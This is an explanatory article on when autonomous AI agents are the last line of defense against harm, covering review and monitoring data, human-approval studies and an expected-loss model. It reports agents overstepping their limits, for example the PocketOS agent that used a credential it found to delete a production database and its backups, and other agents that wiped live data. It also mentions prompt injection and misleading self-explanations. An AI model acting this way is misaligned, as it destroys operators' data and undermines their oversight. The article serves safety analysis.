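# Autonomous AI agents that are the last line of defense: detecting missing safeguards and deciding how cautious to be

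## What it means for an agent to be the last line of defense

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, which are programs that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing files or spending money. A person still has to decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a company's database could delete it through a bad decision of its own. The companies that develop such models therefore put other protections around them, and they describe the model's own judgment as one protection among several. That description is false for some agents and some actions. An agent is the last line of defense when nobody looks at its action, no automatic check would stop it, and nothing could reverse it afterward.

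### Agents, tool calls and operators

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, whereas ordinary software follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. In the post's example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip transcribes each one, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it doesn't have the figure for the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

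Submitting the claim is a tool call. The model writes a request to a named program, the surrounding software runs the program, and the result comes back as new text for the model to read. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes the same cycle and warns that some tool calls have side effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An action chain, such as the short one in the receipts example, is a sequence of tool calls toward one goal in which each call builds on the results of earlier ones.

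The operator is the business or developer that deploys the agent, writes its standing instructions and decides what it may access or change. (OpenAI calls this party the "developer", and in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that ranks agents by how much they do without their user, an "operator" is a user who directs most of the work.) The operator is often a different firm from the provider, the company that trained the model, and the user who types the request may belong to neither. So the provider makes general statements about safety, but the operator decides many of the facts that make them true or false in a particular case.

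### The usual safeguards

Here, a safeguard means anything other than the model's own judgment that can prevent, stop or undo a harm. An agent in ordinary commercial use may have several kinds of safeguard.

The first safeguards are the provider's own. They include classifiers, which are automated systems that read text and label it, for instance as a likely attempt at fraud. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* lists detection models that flag content based on the company's usage policy, filters that may block a reply when those models flag a prompt, and more sensitive filters for users who repeatedly break the policy. Anthropic says none of these is failsafe. Account monitoring adds another layer by looking at a user's behavior over weeks rather than at single messages. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban a user, and it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according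 to its *System Trust and Reporting*. OpenAI also runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer a case to law enforcement if someone faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

The operator adds more mechanical safeguards. Permissions decide which tool calls go through. Anthropic explains that users of Claude's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. Isolation limits what a permitted action can reach. An agent in a sandbox, a closed-off and disposable computing environment, can delete everything there without doing damage, as long as the sandbox contains it. For this purpose, OpenAI borrows the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI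 also wants every grant of autonomy to include a timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one.

Another possible safeguard is human review, in which a person examines an action before it takes effect or soon enough afterward to reverse it. The person can review a single step or a whole plan. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can read, edit and approve a plan before the agent carries out any of it. Review after the fact depends on logs of what the agent did. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists audit logs among the features for enterprise customers, and an administrator who reads them the next morning can revoke a password, restore a file or correct the agent's instructions.

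Backups don't prevent damage, but they may undo much of it. Railway hosts software for other companies, and its *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes several layers of backups for Postgres, a common type of database. One layer is snapshots of the storage volume that holds the database. Another continuously copies a record of changes to separate storage, which lets the customer restore the database to any moment within a set period.

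### The assurance and the reason for it

OpenAI and Anthropic both present the model as one layer in this stack. OpenAI writes that the *Model Spec* is "just one component of our overall safety strategy" because model behavior alone cannot deal with every risk. A later OpenAI post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), lists monitoring, policy enforcement and product features as further layers and endorses "defense in depth", the practice of stacking protections so that one can fail without disaster. Anthropic made a similar point in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behavior it wants from the model. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that training might not produce what the constitution describes, so the company also relies on evaluations, safeguards against misuse, investigations of alignment failures and research into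 how the models work internally.

The assurance is the statement, or the unspoken assumption, that other safeguards exist, so the model need not act as if it were the only one. The clearest example of how this permission changes behavior is OpenAI's treatment of knowledge that has both good and bad uses. A shop owner might ask which shoplifting methods are popular, and so might a thief. A model that believed it was the only safeguard against theft would have some reason to refuse. The same reasoning would apply to questions about locks, medicines and tax law, since almost anything worth knowing can help somebody do harm. OpenAI considers refusal the wrong response and says the model should list the common methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out. In OpenAI's view, withholding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical, and what a thief does with the answer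 counts as human misuse. The company can act against the thief's account, which makes the helpful answer easier to defend.

Too much caution makes an AI less useful to honest users, as very strict safeguards show. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters were so sensitive that the question "What is protein?" moved a journalist's conversation to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The model itself didn't refuse the question, but a model that tried never to let a dangerous request past would presumably treat honest users in much the same way.

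The rationale is sound, but the assurance is a single general statement about a very large number of deployments, and neither the model nor the provider can see most of what would make it true in any one of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows "what safeguards exist outside the model" and gives this as one reason for writing explicit policies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, reports that most tool calls appear to come from agents with at least one safeguard. It cautions that an agent that seems to run alone may have human reviewers further downstream, where Anthropic cannot observe them. Anthropic could also overestimate the safeguards if a check that appears in an agent's instructions does not work.

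### A definition

The ordinary meaning of "last line of defense" is so loose that an agent could hardly apply it. Let *a* be an action the agent could take, and *h* a harm that might follow from it. A safeguard is *effective* against the pair (*a*, *h*) if, should the agent take *a* and *h* start to follow, the safeguard would prevent *h*, stop it or undo it in time. The agent is the last line of defense for (*a*, *h*) when no safeguard is effective against that pair.

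The words "in fact" matter because a safeguard can exist on paper without working. A *nominal* safeguard is one that exists on paper, such as a setting, a policy, or a name in an approval field. To also be effective, it must cover the route the action takes, respond to this type of harm, do so before the damage is final, and have the power to block or reverse it. A safeguard at Railway failed the first of these conditions. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, but deletions sent through its programming interface took effect at once, and an agent used that interface to delete a company's database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. It also recovered the data, which shows why the definition has to specify the harm. The agent turned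 out not to be the last line of defense against permanent data loss, though it probably was against the disruption in the meantime.

The definition concerns one action and one harm, so the same agent can be the last line of defense for one action and not for another. Suppose a coding agent edits a file in a project under version control, a system that keeps every earlier version, and a colleague will read the change before it reaches customers. If the edit contains a bug, there are several chances to catch it. An hour later, the same agent, with the same permissions, deletes a storage volume that has no backup, and there is no later chance to catch a mistake. An agent can also be the last line of defense against one harm from an action but not another. If it publishes a file of customer records by mistake, the owner can reverse the change to the web page within a minute by taking the file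 down, but anyone who copied the records in that minute still has them.

Three conditions are easy to run together here. An action is *unreviewed* if no person examines it before it takes effect or soon enough afterward to reverse it. It is *unmonitored* if no automated check would recognize the danger and either block the action or raise an alarm in time. It is *unrecoverable* if nothing can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost. An agent is the last line of defense only where all three hold for the harm in question. (Permissions and isolation do their work earlier, by settling whether the action can do damage at all. An action that they stop poses no further problem.)

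An agent's action can be unreviewed, unmonitored or unrecoverable without being the other two. When an agent writes code overnight, no one reviews it until morning and perhaps nothing monitors it, but version control keeps the edits recoverable. An unreviewed bank transfer may be hard to get back, but a fraud-detection system can still monitor it. A letter to a customer can't be recovered once sent and may never go through an automated check, but a manager can review it first. People who call an agent "autonomous" or "unsupervised" usually mean that no one reviews its actions, which alone does not make it the last line of defense.

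### Safeguards that exist mostly on paper

If an operator logs every tool call but nobody reads the log, the agent is still the last line of defense against most harms. A log serves as a safeguard only when someone reads it in time to act, and even then only against harms that can still be reversed. Someone who learns on Monday that an agent emailed confidential files to a stranger on Friday can correct the agent's instructions, and so perhaps prevent the next such email, but cannot take back Friday's. A log that nobody reviewed can still help with recovery if the damage comes to light in another way. If a customer complains, for example, engineers may be able to use the log to work out exactly what to restore.

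An agent can be the last line of defense even when a person formally approves its actions, because that person may have stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention after a long run of permission prompts. People approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a controlled study in the same post is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each tester's coding session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about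 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

Developers guarding their own work may well do better than these testers, who had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval with its automated check. The automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. As a second layer behind the check, the human approver would therefore have caught about 5 percent of what it missed, well below the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that the testers caught overall. This estimate rests on only six commands, but it suggests that people and the check tend to miss the same ones. If so, a second layer adds less protection than one would expect from its performance alone.

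If a person approves everything, their approval is not a safeguard, and the agent is the last line of defense even when the record shows that a human approved each action. Most approvers catch some problems and miss others, and the same people can be attentive at one point and inattentive at another. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. The agent can't look up whether a particular approver would catch a particular command, so it has to work with a credence, the probability it should assign to a claim given its evidence. That probability also depends on how often the agent asks for approval. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything, so an agent that asks too often may weaken the safeguard it is trying to use.

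A backup stored on the same volume as the original database protects against some harms but not others. If the agent corrupts some entries, the copy can restore them, so the agent is not the last line of defense against that harm. If the agent deletes the volume, it also deletes the copy, so it is the last line of defense. An agent that relies on an inventory listing only "backups: yes" can't distinguish the two cases. Backups can also fail for reasons other than location. Railway tells its customers that "a backup you have never restored is unverified" and recommends a practice restoration before an emergency. Until someone has tried restoring it, a backup is a nominal safeguard that may or may not be effective.

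### A filter for misuse is not a filter for mistakes

The remaining case is the provider's own layer, which the assurance most directly describes. If the provider's filters and account monitoring work as intended, would they catch an agent about to delete the wrong database for an honest user?

Anthropic's monitoring and detection models would very likely not catch an agent that misunderstands a legitimate request, because they exist to enforce its usage policy, which concerns what people use the model to do. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses: tracking individuals without their consent, building websites that imitate legitimate ones, flooding emergency services with messages, installing malware, and moving money without authorization. Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive, but every example on it involves a person using an agent for a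 bad purpose.

Mistakes are a large part of the problem with agents. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake about how far the damage will reach, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. An outsider may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time. None of the four involves a user with bad intentions. Anthropic trains its models to recognize prompt injection and monitors traffic to block real attacks. Overeagerness and honest mistakes are harder for a misuse filter to catch because the words look innocent. A command that deletes the wrong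 database may differ from the correct one by a single name, and only someone who knows which database customers depend on can tell them apart.

The remedies for misuse do not carry over to accidents either. Banning an account keeps a malicious person from trying again, but it does not help a user who has just lost three years of records to an agent's error. The argument from the shoplifting example also fails to carry over. Someone with a list of shoplifting methods still has to go to the shop, get past the staff and risk arrest, so the model was never the only safeguard. When an agent issues a deletion command, there may be nothing to stop the deletion. An assurance that rests on safeguards against misuse can therefore be entirely true without covering accidents.

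A provider can build a filter for accidents, as Anthropic has in Claude Code. This automated check targets actions that Anthropic describes as "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", whoever or whatever causes them. Inside the company, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand running units of software. But the check is part of Anthropic's own apps, so a business that builds a different agent on the same model would have to supply its own.

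OpenAI's document draws a similar boundary, though it does not present it as a limit on the assurance. It separates harmful instructions from execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. OpenAI cites usage policies and action against accounts as safeguards against human misuse. For execution errors, it recommends only steps for the model to take: controlling side effects, trying to avoid errors of fact and reasoning, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI may have other checks in place that a document about model behavior might not mention.

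## How often agents act without review, and what happened when a safeguard was missing

The most detailed public figures on unsupervised agents come from a study of customer use that Anthropic published in February 2026. Outsiders would struggle to collect such figures because only the provider sees requests from thousands of businesses' agents.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other businesses use to build agents on its models. Claude read each call together with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, then judged how complex the task was, whether a person was involved, what safeguards applied and whether anyone could undo the action. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement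 for human approval. In 73 percent, a person seemed to be involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

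These estimates of human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked a set of classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes counted people who weren't supervising the agent. For example, a transcript may contain a human's message only because the agent's job is to moderate or analyze it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as upper bounds on human involvement. There are also errors in the other direction, because Claude couldn't see safeguards outside the text it was reading. Some of the riskiest calls look like security tests with nothing real at stake.

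The sample also counts calls rather than deployments, so the share of agents that eventually do something irreversible could be much larger than the low figure for calls. For example, if an agent makes 124 edits to a document and then emails it to a client, only 0.8 percent of its calls are irreversible, but every run ends with an irreversible action.

### The overlap between irreversible and unguarded actions

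Anthropic's percentages don't show how many actions were both irreversible and unguarded, the combination that makes an agent the last line of defense. Of about 1 million calls in the sample, about 8,000 were irreversible and about 200,000 had no apparent safeguard. The share of calls that were both could be anywhere from zero, if all the irreversible calls had a safeguard, to 0.8 percent, if none did.

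If irreversible calls lacked safeguards as often as other calls, 0.008 × 0.20 = 0.16 percent of calls would be both irreversible and without safeguards, or about 1,600 calls in the sample. There is no particular reason to expect the rates to be equal. Operators have more reason to require approval for payments and outgoing mail than for reading a file, which would lower the share. But people are less involved in complex tasks, which would raise the share if those tasks also contain more of the irreversible actions.

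The closest thing to a joint measurement of risk and autonomy is Anthropic's chart of clusters of similar tool calls. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 on how much harm it could do and on how independently the agent was acting. Few clusters had high averages on both scales. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, and agents that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 and 3.6. A cluster about planting hidden code to steal access keys averaged 8.0 and 6.0, but many of those calls were probably tests. We can't tell from the averages whether the riskiest call in a cluster was also unsupervised. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, which would include the most unusual deployments.

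Newer figures cover usage but not safeguards. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. According to the report, coding agents are active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025, and Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. If the proportion of actions that are both irreversible and unguarded has stayed the same, the number of such actions has presumably grown a great deal.

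### Approving less and interrupting more

Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company can follow whole sessions in it, which it can't do for other firms' agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which Claude Code acts without asking permission, in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic has since made its automated check the default, so a session without manual approval may now have another safeguard instead.

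In the same study, new users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. This is evidence against the idea that people stop supervising an agent once they trust it. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

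How much protection interruptions give depends partly on why people interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections probably prevented damage, but most interruptions look like routine guidance.

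How well watching works as a safeguard also depends on how much time the user has to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone watching a long rewrite of a program can see it going wrong and stop it, but has almost no chance to interrupt a deletion that takes effect in a single call. Irreversible actions are often this sudden, so watching protects against them less well than against slow mistakes.

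On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, while the largest group, 35 percent, were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

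### How much a human reviewer catches

Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which a scripted agent attempted 18 actions across everyday tasks. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

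Yan compared three arrangements. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. For others, a model reviewed each action. The rest set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

Rules written in advance were the weakest arrangement. People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then they often approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through under the rules, a person had approved 133.

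Yan's figures also imply what share of overreach actions, the ones people had never asked for, each arrangement blocked. Each rule-writer wrote four rules, so the 140 rules came from 35 people. They faced 245 overreach actions in total and blocked 97, or about 40 percent. Adding the reported differences gives about 54 percent for automated review and about 60 percent for individual approval, where people looked at every action separately.

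Yet 60 percent is far better than the result in Anthropic's coding study, where paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants judged only 18 actions and read descriptions rather than code. More than a third of those actions were overreach, whereas in ordinary use a bad action may come after hundreds of harmless ones. People would therefore probably catch less than 60 percent in daily life, although they might look more carefully if their own money or files were at stake. The automated reviewer did worse than the one in the coding study, which blocked 89 percent. This may be because a reviewer can often recognize a destructive command from its text, but has to infer what the user wanted in order to recognize overreach.

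Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human review may also get worse the longer people rely on agents. They start from an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Users of AI agents have to judge the agent's work while doing their own, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, which is known as automation bias. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

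Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and employers to rotate reviewers and keep up their skills. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, people who use chatbots for writing, and programmers' accounts of their own work, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any particular size.

Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. But they may still get worse at checking single commands while staying good at noticing when a project is going the wrong way. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, which is consistent with this explanation.

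Imperfect review also raises the estimate of how often nothing would stop a mistake. Suppose that irreversible calls have safeguards as often as other calls do, and that each of their safeguards is a person who approves the action. If reviewers catch 60 percent of mistakes, as Yan's participants did, 52 percent of mistakes in irreversible calls would get through: the 20 percent with no safeguard, plus 40 percent of the other 80 percent. The share of all calls at which a mistake would get through rises from 0.16 to about 0.42 percent. If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent, it rises to about 0.71 percent, close to the maximum of 0.8 percent. Many real safeguards are mechanical and much more reliable than this, so the calculation shows only how much the estimate depends on what "has a safeguard" means.

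### PocketOS and its backups, April 2026

We can't calculate what percentage of agent actions cause harm from incident reports, because owners don't publish every deletion and nobody knows how many harmless actions agents take. But the better reports describe what people believed was protecting them.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI failures, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers used. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agree on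 the main events. The agent was working on something else when it decided to delete a storage volume, and it sent the command using an access token it found on the user's machine. The deletion bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay.

Crane had assumed that several safeguards were in place. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete databases. Crane had also counted on Railway's volume backups, and both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules told the agent not to take destructive actions that nobody had requested. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, and wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

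The agent had several warnings available. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the token came from a file unrelated to the task. It could have checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Railway's documentation also stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Part of this list comes from the explanation the agent gave when Crane asked for one. Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. But the agent could have made each of these checks, whatever its reasoning was.

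The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway later recovered all of the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer has set up backups, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane had relied on safeguards that didn't stop the deletion, and apparently didn't know about the off-site copies, so an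 agent that asked its operator about backups would have received the wrong answer.

### A production database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

The evidence for this case is a Reddit post by an anonymous developer, so the details are unverified. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to July 28. The fullest account is Antipov's Russian article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), whose title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, directly to a personal website's live database. The agent had permission to run commands and to repair the database's structure by itself.

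The agent assumed that isolation would protect the live database. It was using Prisma, a program for managing the structure of databases. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can rebuild one of them in a "shadow database", a disposable space that it empties first. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database. The developer seems to have assumed more loosely that the agent would not wipe the data, and complained in the post that less capable models had worked on the same project without ever wiping anything.

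The clearest warning was in the agent's own command, which contained the address of the live database where a disposable one belonged. The agent could also have noticed that the files Prisma was about to use to rebuild the structure were out of date, since they lacked two of the tables. A human reviewer might easily have missed the problem, because the danger was in one of the settings after the command's name. The command was called "migrate diff", and programmers use "diff" for a comparison that changes nothing.

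Antipov reports that the reset affected all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews, and nearly 130 entries about the tools the website compared. Within minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage, told the developer what had happened, and said it was at fault. Backups restored only part of the data, but the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources. The site was a personal project, not a critical service, so the harm was mainly extra work.

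### A television series, October 2026

A Swedish case that attracted international coverage in October probably did not involve an agent. The newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, repeated the claim that hundreds of days of work could not be recovered. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement.

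TV4 investigated claims that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of one of its reality shows. It concluded that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Earlier, Euronews had presented the claim as a question in its headline, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), and a day later *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) still cited only unnamed sources. TV4 was investigating its own program, so its finding isn't independent, but it is better evidence than the anonymous claims.

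People had assumed a backup would protect the series, but it failed. The reports do not make clear whether TV4 or Mastiff was relying on it. If TV4 is right, no agent was there to notice the problem, and the original story gave no details of what an agent might have seen. The edited version was lost, but the raw footage survives, so the editors can cut the series again. The premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027. People make this kind of mistake without AI too, and a count of agent incidents based on early headlines would have included this one.

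### Copies that were not separate

In two other 2026 cases, as in the July one, an agent mistook something real for something disposable. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began to destroy the live system, including a database with years of course data. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but the safeguard separating them from the live system failed because a small setup mistake on a new laptop made the automation confuse the two. An agent in that position could have compared its list of duplicates with what was running before deleting anything.

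In September, an agent told to change only a test copy deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. The cause was a Windows junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, as SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also reports. The user had assumed the test copy was separate from the original, but a path that seemed to stay inside the copy could lead to the real files. Windows can list such links, so the agent could have looked for them first.

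In these cases, the useful check would have been to inspect the files or the database itself. Following instructions would have been enough at PocketOS but not here, because an agent told to work only on the test copy can delete the original without realizing it. Asking the user whether the copy was safe to change would not have helped much either, because the user believed that it was.

One owner was luckier because the agent could not reach every copy of his files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross adds that Baude got the files back from Dropbox, a storage service that keeps earlier versions of files.

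## How a missing safeguard changes the expected harm

PocketOS and the other owners relied on safeguards that turned out to be missing or weaker than they thought. An agent whose safeguards might also be missing or weak has to decide how careful to be before it knows whether anything would catch its mistake. One standard way is to compare expected losses. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, or the average loss per action if the agent took the same risk many times.

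### The calculation

Let *p* be the probability that an action goes wrong and *L* the loss if nothing catches the error. Each safeguard lets through some share of the harm, *s*, which is 0 for a perfect safeguard and 1 for a missing one. With two safeguards,

expected loss = *p* × *L* × *s*₁ × *s*₂

The agent is the last line of defense when every *s* equals 1.

Suppose an action has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, a reviewer catches 90 percent of errors, and backups recover 80 percent of the loss from errors the reviewer misses. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = $40. It rises to $200 with only the reviewer, $400 with only the backups, and $2,000 with neither. Removing both safeguards therefore makes the expected loss fifty times as large, even though the agent's competence and the command are unchanged.

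If the action is irreversible, only review before it takes effect still lowers the expected loss, because backups and later review can't undo it.

### Doubt about the assurance

Suppose the agent is 95 percent confident in the assurance that both safeguards exist, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that neither does. The expected loss is 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $138. The unlikely case that neither exists accounts for $100 of that, or almost three quarters.

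The same arithmetic applies across a provider's whole customer base. If a thousand agents each take this action, the 950 with both safeguards have total expected losses of $38,000, while the other 50 have total expected losses of $100,000. The provider's statement that its agents have safeguards is true for 95 percent of them, but most of the expected loss comes from the remaining 5 percent. An agent that treats the statement as certain underestimates its expected loss by a factor of about three and a half.

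Now suppose the agent can pause, for example to ask someone, and that pausing costs $100 in delay and attention but removes the whole risk. Pausing pays when the expected loss of going ahead exceeds $100. If *c* is the agent's credence in the assurance, the break-even point is where

*c* × $40 + (1 − *c*) × $2,000 = $100

which gives *c* = 1,900 / 1,960, or about 97 percent. The agent should pause if it is any less confident than that. We would normally act on a claim that we thought was 95 percent likely to be true, but here it isn't likely enough.

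The threshold depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. This table keeps the other invented numbers the same:

| Possible loss | Expected loss with both safeguards | Expected loss with neither | When a $100 pause pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.40 | $20 | Never |
| $10,000 | $4 | $200 | Credence below 51% |
| $100,000 | $40 | $2,000 | Credence below 97% |
| $200,000 | $80 | $4,000 | Credence below 99.5% |
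| $500,000 | $200 | $10,000 | Always |

For losses below $5,000, the agent should go ahead even if it is sure that both safeguards are missing. Above $250,000, it should pause even if it is sure that both are in place. Its confidence in the assurance affects the decision only when the loss is between those two figures. So a mostly true assurance can be a good guide for small or reversible actions but a poor one for large irreversible ones.

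The calculation assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, which real pauses do not do. If the person the agent asks catches only 60 percent of errors, about the rate Yan's participants achieved when they approved each action, the threshold falls from 97 to about 94 percent. If the person catches only 13.6 percent, as in Anthropic's coding study, it falls to about 65 percent, because the pause costs the same but prevents much less harm. The calculation also treats one loss of $100,000 as no worse than a hundred losses of $1,000. A small business might survive the small losses but go bankrupt from the large one, in which case the agent should be more careful than these figures suggest.

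### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if each share describes the errors that reach that safeguard. In the example, backups recover 80 percent of what gets past the reviewer, but a company is more likely to know how often its backups work across all errors. If they fail for a fifth of all errors, and every error the reviewer misses is among that fifth, the backups recover none of the errors that reach them, and the expected loss is $200 instead of $40.

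If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 percent of the time. If they always fail for the same reason, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and the second adds no protection. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, who wrote about redundancy in government, on a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. A second independent circuit reduces the chance of having no brakes to 1 in 100, and a third reduces it to 1 in 1,000, but all three are useless if the driver forgets to press the pedal.

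When one cause disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it common-cause failure. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped near Jakarta because the plane had flown into volcanic ash. Even a rare shared cause limits how much extra safeguards help. Suppose that each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, and that one percentage point of this comes from a cause that disables all of them. Two safeguards then fail together about 1.8 percent of the time and three about 1.1 percent, compared with 1 percent and 0.1 percent if they were independent. Adding more safeguards can't reduce the figure below 1 percent.

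Software safeguards often fail from the same cause. One command deleted both the PocketOS database and its volume backups, and the human testers in Anthropic's coding study seemed to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated check.

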